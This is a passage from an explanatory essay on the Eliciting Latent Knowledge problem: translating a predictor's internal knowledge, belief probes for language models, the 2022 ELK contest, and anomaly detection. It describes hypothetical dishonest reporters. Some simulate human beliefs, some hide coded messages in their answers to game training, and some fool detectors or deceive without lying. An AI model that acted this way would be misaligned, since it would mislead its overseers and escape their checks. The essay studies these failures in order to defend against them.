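Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that they could. As in the cake example, they would leave the large questions about the future to later, wiser people, and they have a rough proposal for how. Someone today would compare possible versions of themselves a day from now, use ELK to check that each version is as it appears, and choose the one they would most trust to decide. That person would choose a successor in the same way, and so on. The AI would then pick the action it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

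Each link needs only a judgment about one day, such as whether the person ate and nobody harmed them. But a chain of good days could still lead to a bad outcome. In one of their examples, a brilliant marketer shows someone a ten-second advertisement, and five years later that person decides to devote their life to making paperclips, even though no daily check would have revealed anything wrong.

As a remedy, they suggest comparing many possible worlds that look equally good to the person today. In nearly all of them, the person saw a different advertisement and thinks the paperclips are a bad idea, so the world where the person favours paperclips deserves less weight. But if most mixtures of gases would slowly drive people mad, the average over possible atmospheres would favour madness, and the AI would need some further reason to prefer the air that people are used to. The AI would also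 have to answer questions about worlds that never came about, which Christiano and colleagues say may remain an open problem even after narrow ELK is solved. So the case for starting with narrow elicitation is much stronger than the case that it would be enough.

### The objection from cheap interpretations

So far, the worry has been that a reporter might ignore the predictor's model and imitate a human. A logician could object that a reporter that translates the predictor's internal state could still translate it wrongly, because it is too easy to find a translation that fits the training answers.

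In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which says what each word refers to. Let $\Gamma$ be the set of human answers and let $N$ be the network's internal states. Training then looks for an interpretation $I$ under which every answer comes out true:

$$N \models_I \gamma \quad \text{for every } \gamma \in \Gamma.$$

Under the intended interpretation, "diamond" refers to whatever represents diamonds in the network. Under another interpretation, it could refer to the network's representation of eggs, or to a scattered set of activations that represents nothing in particular, as long as the answers come out true.

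An example with invented numbers shows how easy it can be to find such readings. Suppose there are 20 training scenes with yes-or-no answers, and the network has a million on-off features that have nothing to do with diamonds and behave like coin flips. Each feature has a $2^{-20}$ chance of matching all 20 answers, so on average about one does. If the reporter can also read "the diamond is there" as "these two features differ", it has about $5 \times 10^{11}$ pairs to choose from, and on average about 480,000 of them match.

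More data eliminates these lucky matches. With 60 scenes, the expected number of matching pairs is less than a millionth. But a stronger version of the objection uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic (the standard formal language of "all", "some" and "not") is true under some interpretation. Logicians know how to construct such interpretations from almost any objects, including the parts of a network, if there are enough of them. A reporter could therefore work out what a human would say and then construct a reading of the network that makes it true. More scenes wouldn't catch this reporter, because it constructs a new reading for each one.

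This reporter gives the same answers as a human simulator but uses an unnecessary dictionary to produce them. A penalty on complexity might remove the dictionary, but that would still leave a human simulator. So the objection adds little to the list of bad answers a reporter might give. It is more useful as a warning about the goal, since "translate the network so that the answers come out true" doesn't describe the direct translator.

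The objector concludes that ELK reduces to one of two other projects. If the developers want answers that are true of the world, they need a system that can find out what is true, which means automating science. If they want to know what the predictor takes to be true, they need to interpret its internals correctly, which means automating interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. The objector prefers automating interpretability and suggests training the reporter to imitate interpretability experts, who could also follow each of the predictor's concepts from when it first appears in training.

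### Do the criteria block it?

ARC's criteria rule out the idea that all readings are equally good. The feature that tracks the screen helps the predictor forecast the footage, but the scattered activations don't. If a reporter uses the scattered activations and reports that nothing is blocking the camera, the breaker can win the round by pointing to the feature that tracks the screen.

That is enough for the game, where the breaker can stipulate what the features do, but it doesn't stop training from selecting the bad reading or let a researcher determine which reading of a real network is right. It also depends heavily on what counts as a feature. If any function of the network's state counts, however complicated, then the function itself may contain the knowledge attributed to the network. Christiano and colleagues recognise this problem and say that the hard cases are those where a human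 concept is a very complicated function of the network's internals, and that the worst are those where the function is more complex than the predictor itself. A reporter can then "make up" the structure that people are looking for.

They also accept much of the claim about interpretability. They think a full definition of how to choose between readings would give a plausible solution to ELK, and that it could serve as either a training loss or a recipe for automated interpretability. Training the reporter to imitate experts is not enough, because it would copy their mistakes and would have nothing to copy for a network that no expert can read.

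The claim about science is weaker, although several of ARC's attempts to improve the training data do resemble automated science. In ELK, the reporter's answers are judged only against what the predictor knows, so a reporter can be good even if the predictor has false beliefs.

Friedl and colleagues represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model and distinguish honesty, which is accurate reporting of those beliefs, from truthfulness. They also assume that every variable has a unique name and that each question names one variable, so in effect the developer and the agent share a vocabulary from the start. This makes it possible to prove theorems about honesty, but it leaves out the problem of choosing a reading.

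### Philosophers on belief in language models

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) ask much the same question about large language models in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, which discusses whether such models have beliefs and how anyone could measure them. A model's own reports aren't reliable evidence of its beliefs, because it only has to produce answers that suit its training. Its behaviour also provides less evidence than a person's does. Someone who keeps buying shares presumably believes they will rise, whereas a language model only produces text.

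One alternative is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on statements labelled true or false and tested them on new topics, with fairly impressive results. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for Meta's LLaMA 30b and tested them on negated versions of statements such as "The earth orbits the sun". A probe that detects belief should change its answer when a statement is negated, since anyone who believes a statement should reject its negation.

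The table gives the accuracy of the probes on statements about scientific facts. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Test statements and training data | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts; trained on other topics | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Negated facts; trained on other topics, without negations | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Negated facts; trained on all topics, plus negated statements about companies | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |

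A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored a little under 20% on the negated facts. The real probes did better than that but worse than guessing. Training on the original version of every test statement, along with negated statements about companies, raised their accuracy to between 53% and 60%, still not much better than guessing. The results for statements about companies were similar. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned something that correlates with truth in the training data but isn't truth. This is evidence that the probes failed, but it doesn't show that models lack beliefs. They also reject general arguments that language models can't have beliefs, because tracking the truth could help a system achieve many other goals. They think that whether a given model tracks the truth is largely an empirical question.

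*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), by the same two philosophers, proposes four standards for calling an internal state belief-like. The state should be accurate, coherent (for example, under negation), uniform across subjects, and used by the model. The use standard resembles ARC's requirement that a feature lower the loss because it tracks something real. Uniformity addresses ad hoc interpretations more directly, since a reporter that constructs a new interpretation for each scene would fail it.

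*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) identifies three flawed assumptions in existing probing methods and proposes a probe with more than two classes, so that it doesn't have to call every statement true or false. Such a probe would suit questions about miasma. Another problem is that nobody can test a lie detector without already knowing what the model believes. Cooney (2026) tried to solve this in *Did you lie?* by using 13 models with hidden beliefs that he had verified in their written reasoning. Only a detector that judges written reasoning remained strong on them, which Cooney attributes partly to how he verified the beliefs. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe. His result also shows that the choice of evidence for belief can favour one detector over another.

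### Which of these disputes matter to ELK?

ELK doesn't require a theory of belief. If a feature in the predictor tracks the screen and improves its forecasts, the owners want that information whether or not philosophers would call it a belief. But they need a way to distinguish the correct interpretation of the network from a trivial one, and no list of criteria yet provides a procedure for doing this.

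The model's training task also matters, especially for language models. A model that predicts camera footage has to track what is in the room, but a model that predicts text often has to track what the writer believes. If the writer is a conspiracy theorist, the next sentence depends more on the theory than on the facts. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) found that many existing probes fail when a model plays such a character. ARC's criteria suggest that a chatbot is a harder case than the SmartVault partly because the truth of a claim may have little effect on the chatbot's loss.

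Other disputes concern more ambitious goals. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2025 for "propositional interpretability", which describes an AI in terms of attitudes such as belief and desire towards particular propositions. One of his central challenges is to build a system that logs all of an AI's relevant attitudes over time. The SmartVault's owners need far less, since they only want to ask about the room. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some models can reliably deceive people without saying anything false. This matters for detecting deception in general, but in ELK it matters only when a misleading answer replaces a better one. If the diamond is gone and someone asks whether it is there, "The camera shows a diamond" may be true, but "no" is a better answer.

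The hardest borderline cases involve distinctions that people haven't made yet. In 1763, nobody knew that "jade" covered two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose the vault holds a piece of jadeite and the AI has a plan that would turn it into nephrite. If asked whether the jade will still be there, the reporter can say "yes" without breaking the rules of narrow elicitation, even if jadeite is what the owners would value once they understood the difference. But as with the chair, the reporter shouldn't explain the stone's unchanged appearance by saying that nothing has happened to it.

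## Why is this work called conceptual technical safety research?

Christiano and colleagues call their work "theoretical research" and describe ELK as an open problem in "alignment theory". They use "conceptual" mostly for particular difficulties. For example, they put off questions about the reporter's architecture because they are "focused on more conceptual difficulties" with penalising computation time. The label "conceptual research" comes from other people, who don't all agree on what it covers.

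### Sorting research by how people can check it

The most careful definition is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He wanted to know whether AI systems could take over alignment research, which depends partly on whether people could tell good AI-written research from bad. Carlsmith therefore sorts research by the means available for evaluating it:

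- In **"number go up" research**, people check whether a precise measure has improved, such as how well a model predicts internet text.
- In **normal science**, they can use experiments or formal methods, though they also have to judge whether an experiment was worth doing and what its results mean. Carlsmith includes mathematics and logic here because people are fairly good at checking proofs.
- In **conceptual research**, neither experiments nor formal methods help much. People think about the work, argue, and come to a view. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates.

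This definition concerns how people can check a result, not how its author arrived at it. Carlsmith calls Einstein's work on relativity a giant conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. A question with a factual answer can still be conceptual if the answer comes too late, as when people have to act on a forecast about 2040 before 2040 arrives.

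Carlsmith lists ELK as an example of conceptual alignment research. The list also includes the early papers on debate and iterated amplification, attempts to formalise agency, and Nick Bostrom's 2014 case for worrying about alignment.

On this definition, the same idea can be conceptual at one time and empirical at another. Carlsmith says that debate would have counted as empirical research if its inventors had been able to test it immediately. The same applies to ELK's baseline strategy. In 2021, there were hardly any models that could show the problem, but anyone with a suitable model can train a reporter on easy questions and measure how it does on harder ones. ARC's worst-case claim remains conceptual, because no experiment can cover every network that training might produce.

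### Where the career guides draw the line

Career guides use broader categories. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* places most technical safety work on a spectrum from empirical to theoretical. Empirical researchers experiment with current systems to learn what will work, while theoretical researchers do "conceptual and mathematical research" aimed at future systems. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* says that theoretical projects need a lot of thinking and writing and maybe a little programming, and that they can be more conceptual or more mathematical. It takes its categories largely from a set of answers by Rohin Shah.

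The guides therefore put theorems and thought experiments in the same broad category, whereas Carlsmith puts theorems with normal science. A mathematician can check the proof of Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem, for example, but the proof can't establish that its definition of honesty is the one the SmartVault's owners need. Carlsmith counts the judgment about the definition as conceptual. He thinks much of the value of formal alignment work is supposed to come from capturing an intuitive idea mathematically, and no formal method can check whether it has succeeded.

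The table applies both schemes to work discussed so far.

| Piece of work | Carlsmith's category | Career guides' category |
|---|---|---|
| The human simulator as a counterexample to the baseline | Conceptual | Theoretical |
| The proof of Friedl and colleagues' theorem | Normal science | Theoretical |
| The claim that the theorem uses the right definition of honesty | Conceptual | Theoretical |
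| The accuracy of a probe on negated statements | Normal science | Empirical |

The guides' categories suit someone choosing a career, who needs to know what the work is like from day to day. Carlsmith's categories are more useful for deciding how much to trust a result.

Neither scheme explains what makes research *alignment* research, but the AI researcher Richard Ngo has proposed a definition. He suggests looking for two features, a focus on models' worst behaviour rather than their average performance and a scientific approach that studies models' cognition as well as their behaviour. He argues that people can't reliably sort research by its effects instead, because major discoveries often turn out to be useful in unexpected ways and alignment researchers disagree about which effects are good.

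ELK clearly has the first feature. It only partly has the second, because it is about what happens inside a predictor, but the predictors are imagined, and Ngo wants a science of real neural networks. His definition also doesn't separate conceptual from empirical work, since an experiment on a network's internal representations could have both features.

### What makes ELK technical

*How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* distinguishes technical research from AI governance and from efforts to build the field. ELK is technical in this sense because a solution has to specify how to change the model and its training while keeping the computation and the loss close to those of the unaligned version. A law or a persuasive warning might reduce the danger from the SmartVault, but it would not count as a solution.

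All the proposals so far have been changes of this kind, which alter the data or add a penalty to the loss. Christiano and colleagues give pseudocode (an outline of a program in semi-formal language) for several of the penalties. Many details are missing, but it is usually clear roughly what a programmer would have to build.

These requirements also make some philosophical questions easier to work on. Nobody has a general account of what it means for an AI's concepts to correspond to human ones. ELK is the more specific problem of finding a training procedure that favours the direct translator over the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues expect their idea of examining why a reporter is consistent to run into philosophical problems that alignment researchers have worked on for years. But they think having two definite reporters to tell apart offers a new way to approach those problems.

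Research can be conceptual without being technical in this sense. Bostrom's case for concern is one example, and Carlsmith's conceptual category also includes overall strategies for making AI safe. Such work may eventually lead to a training procedure, but people can judge it without one.

### The conceptual work that ELK leaves out

ELK is also much narrower than most alignment theory. Christiano and colleagues say that they aren't working on any of the following:

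- the complexity or incoherence of human values;
- the incentives of powerful optimisers;
- what "agency" means, or "corrigibility" (roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off);
- milder forms of optimisation, or the tendency of a measure to become misleading once someone optimises for it;
- how to design an AI that reasons well about philosophy;
- decision theory, or how to specify what would have happened if an agent had acted differently;
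- what "honesty" means, or what it means to really understand what a model is doing.

Most of these are conceptual problems by any of the definitions above. Christiano and colleagues leave them out because they think it is much harder to solve a problem, or even to say what a solution should do, without a concrete situation that needs one. The SmartVault is such a situation for honesty. If the predictor has inferred that a thief took the diamond, people can tell without first defining honesty that "yes, it's still there" is a bad answer. Someone who started with the definition would have to deal with half-truths and misleading implications, which may never matter to the vault's owners.

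Excluding these problems is partly a decision about what to do first. Christiano and colleagues expect some of them to come up again in the search for a solution, and a few already have. Their informal criteria for knowledge are a first attempt to say what it means to understand a model. Their plan to leave hard questions about the future to a chain of wiser people avoids describing human values now, but it still depends on assumptions about them.

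The original ELK work also differs from mathematical theory. Its equations and worked probabilities illustrate the arguments but don't prove a general result. Readers can verify the arithmetic in the example about suspicious correlations, but no calculation of this kind could show that every dishonest reporter would fail the check. Players of the builder-breaker game have to judge for themselves who has won, because they have no theorem or dataset to settle it. ARC's later work on the problem is considerably more mathematical.

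### How weak is judgment as a test?

Many machine-learning researchers told Christiano and colleagues that they were sceptical of theoretical alignment research because it lacks good feedback and is only tenuously connected to real risks. Christiano and colleagues share many of these concerns. They think reliable progress is very difficult without something like experiment or proof, and that many of the questions alignment theorists ask will turn out to be subtly ill-posed or unhelpful.

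*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* argues that its method provides enough feedback because it uses only strategies and counterexamples that seem possible to make precise. It also says the work stays tied to real risks, because each counterexample corresponds to a scenario where an AI deliberately and permanently takes control from humanity.

This kind of feedback can expose a muddled idea, but it can't show whether real networks behave like the imagined ones. ELK therefore still fits Carlsmith's definition of conceptual research. He thinks people have a fairly weak record of evaluating such research, since they disagree about it much more persistently than they do about the sciences. But he thinks philosophers show a reasonable amount of agreement about which work is good, even where they agree little about the answers.

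ELK seems similar. It is hard to deny that the human simulator fits the baseline's training data, but people agree much less about what follows from this. Even Christiano, Cotra and Xu, who wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*, disagreed about whether the worst-case problem was solvable. Christiano put the chance that it was solvable at perhaps 50%.

A comment in the discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests dropping Carlsmith's categories and talking only about how easy progress is to verify. In biology, for example, some people work out the answer early from indirect evidence and can then collect more and more direct evidence until everyone else has to accept it. Philosophers usually can't do this, so bad ideas survive much longer. Carlsmith agrees that ease of verification is what ultimately matters, but he thinks experiments and formal methods are among the most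 important things that make verification easy.

The suggestion works well for ELK because its claims vary so much in how easy they are to check. It is easy to check that two reporters agree on every training scene in a simple example, but much harder to verify that ELK contains much of the difficulty of aligning AI, which is one of the main reasons Christiano and colleagues give for working on it.

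### Experiments need concepts too

Another comment in the same discussion objects that Carlsmith underestimates how much normal science depends on conceptual work. The commenter had looked up how long certain neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed after a nerve cell releases them, and found two figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. The commenter imagines a strict empiricist who repeats both experiments and gets the same results. She tries other methods, most of which support the longer figure, and concludes that biology is messy. The commenter argues that one of the experiments actually relied on a false assumption and wasn't measuring reabsorption at all. To find the error, she would have had to ask what the experiment was really measuring.

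The commenter expects some empirical alignment research to have the same problem. The probes that Levinstein and Herrmann tested are a plausible example, since measuring their accuracy on the original statements couldn't have shown that they would fail on negated ones. To test for that failure, someone first had to think about how a representation of belief should change when a statement is negated.

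Carlsmith replies that his definition doesn't depend on the kind of thinking involved. When someone suggests that an experiment measured the wrong thing, other people can often test the suggestion, so the work still counts as normal science. By this standard, the test with negated statements is empirical, even though devising it took conceptual thinking.

The commenter answers that this only helps with ideas somebody has already put forward. People can usually check an AI reviewer's claim that a paper overlooks something important, but they can't check a claim that it overlooks nothing. The builder-breaker game has the same limitation, since nobody can verify that a surviving strategy has no counterexample.

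### Should alignment ideas be put in machine-learning terms?

ELK restates an older problem, ontology identification, in the language of machine learning. Alignment researchers disagree about whether such translations are worthwhile.

*The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* argues that the alignment field made a significant mistake by putting so much effort into explaining its concepts in machine-learning terms. In the older machine-learning picture, developers gave an AI its goal by choosing a reward function, so even the idea of giving it an instruction in plain English had no natural place. Alignment researchers used other concepts, such as corrigibility and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, for instance that it is in training), and the essay claims that these turned out to describe language models better. It also claims that explaining them in machine-learning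 terms took a lot of work, had little effect on how machine-learning researchers thought, and sometimes confused the alignment researchers themselves.

One of its examples is the term "goal misgeneralization", which describes an AI behaving well in training but pursuing the wrong goal in new situations. The term suggests that there is a correct way to generalise from the training data and that the AI has missed it. According to the essay, the more basic problem is that "correct generalization" isn't well defined.

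A similar objection applies to ELK. Trying to train a reporter that generalises honestly assumes there is a correct translation from the predictor's concepts to human ones, which nobody can yet define in general. This matters for cases like the jade that turns into a different mineral, where people haven't yet made the distinction they would care about. It matters much less for a stolen diamond, because the right answer is clear without a general theory. ELK's technical formulation seems to have narrowed the problem rather than misrepresented it.

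The essay also acknowledges that machine-learning researchers are good at pushing others to be more precise and to use existing literature. ELK seems to have benefited from similar precision. Older discussions described the danger that an AI would learn "whatever gets the button pressed", but Christiano and colleagues could use the loss and the limit on computation to ask exactly when a penalty would favour one reporter over another. This is some evidence against the essay's advice to protect new alignment ideas from machine-learning thinking while they are still fragile.

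The essay's criticism is perhaps more convincing for projects that adapt an idea so that people can run experiments on it immediately. It singles out OpenAI's research on weak-to-strong generalization, which tested whether supervision from a weak model could bring out the abilities of a stronger one. The essay calls this research unpromising from the start because it stayed within machine-learning concepts. One reply says the framing was meant to let machine-learning researchers contribute to alignment, but agrees that it didn't work out. Another says it isn't realistic to delay empirical work until there is a scientific understanding of honesty.

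*Position: "AI Alignment" Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* recommends that researchers reduce the confusion by distinguishing alignment as a high-level ideal from the "alignment proxies" they use in empirical work. In ELK, the ideal is a reporter that answers honestly even where nobody can check. A natural proxy is the reporter's accuracy on questions that people can check, but a human simulator could get a perfect score on those.

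## What came of the problem as a theoretical programme?

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest that let anyone play the builder and propose training strategies. A strategy won a prize if ARC thought it handled every counterexample ARC had already listed, even if it then failed on a new one. ARC received 197 proposals and paid $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000.

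Some entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. Entrants converged more than ARC had expected. ARC had a counterexample for each of the main families of proposals, though it was less sure of some counterexamples than others.

| Proposal | Why honesty might win | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise reporters that help to predict human behaviour | A human simulator contains a model of the human | A human simulator so scrambled that nobody can reuse its parts |
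| Reward reporters that help another AI | True answers carry useful information | The reporter uses its answers as a code |
| Penalise abrupt changes in the answers | A human simulator changes its answer as soon as a trick becomes undetectable | Small changes in the predictor's state may stand for large changes in the world |
| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter reads | Honest answers can come from a few early variables | Fewer variables may settle what people will believe than what is true |
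| Compress the predictor's state first | This discards what a reporter needs to guess human beliefs | The most compact summary may itself come from simulating a human |
| Change one answer, rerun the predictor and check the other answers | Changing an honest answer should have sensible consequences | The reporter detects the change and simulates a human who has been told about it |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | Staying honest takes only small updates | The predictor adds an entirely new way of predicting |

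### A reporter that helps another AI

The second proposal in the table was the most popular among the prizewinners. It improves on the simpler idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator can get that simpler reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick a story that fits the footage.

To prevent this, the trainers can train a second AI to do some task using the reporter's answers, most often guessing the predictor's internal activations, and reward the reporter when the second AI does well. Random stories should be of little use to a second AI with limited computing power, because working back from a story to the activations could be very hard.

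But the reporter can still cheat by hiding a message in its answers, which is called steganography. Suppose, for illustration, that the honest answer to some question is "yes" in 90% of scenes, and people can't tell which scenes those are. An honest answer then carries about 0.47 bits of information on average. If the reporter instead uses "yes" to mean that some unrelated feature of the predictor is switched on, and that feature is on half the time, each answer carries a full bit. Training would therefore favour the dishonest answer, because it conveys more information. A reporter can also hide information in its choice of wording.

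ARC thought such channels were nearly always available, so it gave only honourable mentions to proposals that failed in this way. The better entries restricted the reporter to a small set of possible answers or stripped out the wording, and also required its answers to be consistent with each other. The reporter then has to encode its message in the choice of a whole plausible world, because it can no longer make up each answer separately.

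That may be too hard to compute, but ARC could imagine cases where it isn't. For instance, what is happening on the dark side of the moon has no bearing on anything the camera shows, so a reporter could give any answer about it. The trainers could leave out such irrelevant questions, but not questions about tampering. Once tampering is possible, the footage leaves much undecided, including whether any tampering took place. A reporter might therefore use its answer to the owners' most important question as part of a code. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption about how badly things could go, so it awarded prizes to the proposals that forced the breaker to make it.

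### What the other counterexamples had in common

The scrambled human simulator is a response to proposals that try to recognise a human simulator by its parts. Trainers could, for example, give a second model the reporter's activations and see whether it learns to predict human behaviour unusually easily. The breaker replies that any reporter has a more complicated version that gives the same answers but is useless for anything else. Cryptographers widely consider it plausible that one can obfuscate a program until its code reveals nothing beyond its outputs, and much weaker scrambling would be enough here. The scrambled simulator could still be simpler and faster than the direct translator, and unscrambling it could be harder than learning to predict humans from scratch.

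An attractive example motivated the proposal about abrupt changes. A thief makes a series of attempts, putting up the screen in 1 second, then 0.5, then 0.25, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two camera frames. The direct translator describes the ninth and tenth attempts in almost the same way. The human simulator reports a theft on the first nine attempts, then says on the tenth that the diamond is safe. But a small change in the world is hard to define. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting "not" barely changes its state but should change an honest reporter's answers a lot.

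Training a series of reporters is perhaps the most interesting of the losing ideas, because many machine-learning researchers are optimistic for a similar reason. They expect a system that is honest early in training to stay honest, because becoming dishonest would take a larger update than staying honest. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that starts to use a second way of modelling the world during training, such as tracking moving objects in the Game of Life as well as single cells. At first the new method contributes very little to the predictions. But an honest reporter needs a new translation for it anyway, and adding a human simulator for that part may be easier. The reporter would then be honest about only some of what the predictor knows, depending on how the predictor represents it.

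Nearly all of these counterexamples assume that simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating honestly. Under that assumption, a bad reporter can use many extra tricks and still be simpler and faster than a good one. The contest therefore produced many new strategies but none that works under this assumption, which had already made the penalties on complexity fail.

### Asking for the usual reason

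Later in 2022, Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* built on the idea of examining why a reporter is consistent, but removed the reporter. Instead, when a plan leads to footage in which the diamond looks safe, the owners ask whether it looks safe for the same reason as in the training scenes.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a compact version of the method. Let $M$ be the model, $x$ an input, and $C$ a detector that returns 1 if the model's output looks catastrophic and 0 if it looks fine. In the SmartVault, $C$ corresponds to the cameras and the people who watch them.

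1. The developers make $C$ robust enough that $M$ can fool it only by deliberately working out how.
2. They find an explanation of why $C(M(x))$ is usually 0 on the training inputs.
3. They use this explanation to build an anomaly detector $A$, which returns 1 when the output looks fine for some other reason.
4. They train the model to minimise $\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{C(M(x)),\,A(x)\}\big]$.

If the thief takes the diamond in plain view, $C$ is 1. If the thief hangs up a perfect screen, $C$ is 0, but $A$ is 1 because the usual explanation (a diamond on the pedestal reflects light into the lens) no longer accounts for the footage. The penalty applies in both cases.

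This is a less ambitious goal than ELK. The owners learn only that something is unusual, and they can't ask the system further questions. But nobody has to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones, the step where ontology identification got stuck. One worry is false alarms, since a vault that stops a thief by a new but sound method also keeps the diamond safe for an unusual reason. The method also depends entirely on step 2, and in 2022 nobody could say what counted as an explanation of a neural network's behaviour.

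### Explanations as estimates

A mathematical proof is one kind of explanation, but few researchers expect to prove much about a large network. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu studied a weaker kind, the heuristic argument, which estimates a quantity by treating things as independent until someone points out a connection between them.

A tiny circuit shows how this works. It takes three random bits and computes $(x_1 \wedge x_2) \wedge (x_2 \wedge x_3)$, where $\wedge$ means "and". Each bit is 1 half the time, so each bracket is 1 a quarter of the time. If the brackets were independent, the circuit would output 1 with probability

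$$\tfrac14 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac1{16}.$$

The right answer is $\tfrac18$, because the output is 1 exactly when all three bits are 1. The estimate is too low because $x_2$ appears in both brackets. Someone who notices this can add the covariance of the two brackets, which measures how far they vary together. The covariance is also $\tfrac1{16}$, so the new estimate is $\tfrac1{16} + \tfrac1{16} = \tfrac18$. Unlike a proof, which is either valid or not, a heuristic argument can start out wrong and improve as people add relevant facts.

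ARC now calls such estimates "mechanistic". It has no formal definition of the word, but the central rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a network takes 20 bits as input, a rough heuristic argument suggests that its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would keep the estimate of 0 for the untested inputs, giving an average of $100/2^{20}$, or about 0.0001, until someone found a structural reason for the pattern.

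That looks perverse if the network really does always output 1, but it makes more sense in light of the human simulator. The simulator's perfect record in training is excellent evidence that there is *some* reason for its correct answers, but the trainers can't tell from the record what that reason is.

### Why there should be an explanation to find

Anomaly detection would fail if a network could behave in some striking way for no reason, because there would be no usual reason to compare with. ARC therefore relies on what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle, that if something happens that a simple heuristic argument implies is extremely unlikely, there is a structural explanation.

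The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account of the agenda, uses the example of a reversible circuit, which never gives the same output for two different inputs. A random reversible circuit behaves roughly like a random shuffle of its possible inputs. With 3 bits there are 8 inputs and 40,320 ways to shuffle them, so the chance that a random shuffle leaves every input unchanged is 1 in 40,320. With 10 bits the chance is negligible. Anyone who found a large circuit that left every input unchanged would therefore look for a reason, such as its second half undoing its first.

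Neyman's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) states a precise conjecture about circuits of this kind. The circuits have $3n$ bits, and the striking property is that no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs to consider, and each has a chance of about $2^{-n}$ of producing such an output, so the probability that none does is roughly

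$$\left(1 - 2^{-n}\right)^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n = 5$ this is about 1 in $10^{14}$. The conjecture claims that there is a fast checking algorithm that accepts some reasonably short explanation for every circuit with the property, but accepts no such explanation for 99% of random circuits. The explanation doesn't have to be a proof, since the algorithm may also accept explanations for a few circuits that lack the property.

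Even if the conjecture is true, an explanation could exist but be impossible to find, so the obfuscated programs from the contest are a problem for ARC itself. If someone could scramble a network's weights well enough, no analysis of the finished network would reveal how it works. ARC's answer is to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it appears. This seems to be the right response to the counterexample, but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this type.

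### Rare catastrophes

From about 2024, ARC put more weight on a second use for explanations. Suppose the developers trust the detector $C$ and can test the model on 10,000 inputs. If the model causes a catastrophe on one input in a million, they will probably see nothing wrong during testing, but the model might receive such an input every day if it is widely used.

Knowledge of the model's structure could help a great deal. Suppose an analysis shows that $C$ returns 1 only if three conditions all hold, that the conditions are independent, and that each has a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then

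$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

Estimating this by testing the whole model would take around $10^{18}$ samples, whereas estimating the three conditions separately takes about 3 million. If developers had such estimates, they could train a model to reduce them without waiting for a catastrophe.

ARC's first empirical paper, which it summarised in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, tried this on a small scale by estimating how often a language model would output a particular rare token (a word or part of one). One method searched for inputs that produce the token, then corrected for the bias the search introduced. Another fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolated from it. Both did better than ordinary sampling. The search method did best, although extrapolation is closer to the kind of method ARC wants.

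This line of work assumes a detector that recognises a catastrophe, which the SmartVault's owners lack. *Competing with sampling* acknowledges this and leaves the problem to anomaly detection.

### Competing with sampling

In 2025, ARC adopted a more specific goal, which it calls the matching sampling principle. The principle states that for any type of network there is a mechanistic estimator that is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. Write $M_\theta(c,x)$ for a network with parameters $\theta$, where $x$ is a random input and $c$ is some context, such as the particular question being asked. The estimator $\mathbb{G}$ receives an explanation $\pi$ of the network that is about as long as $\theta$ or shorter. On average over contexts, it must satisfy

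$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

in roughly the time it takes to run the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times. The right-hand side is the error that sampling would have with that many runs. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the estimator competes with 10,000 samples.

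Without the context, the estimator would only have to find one average, and the "explanation" could just be that average. An explanation can't list the answers for every possible context, so it has to convey something about how the network works.

ARC aims only to match sampling on networks in general, because some contain randomness that nobody can explain. It expects an estimator that never does worse than sampling to do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. That expectation is plausible and is the part that matters most for safety, but the results so far don't test it.

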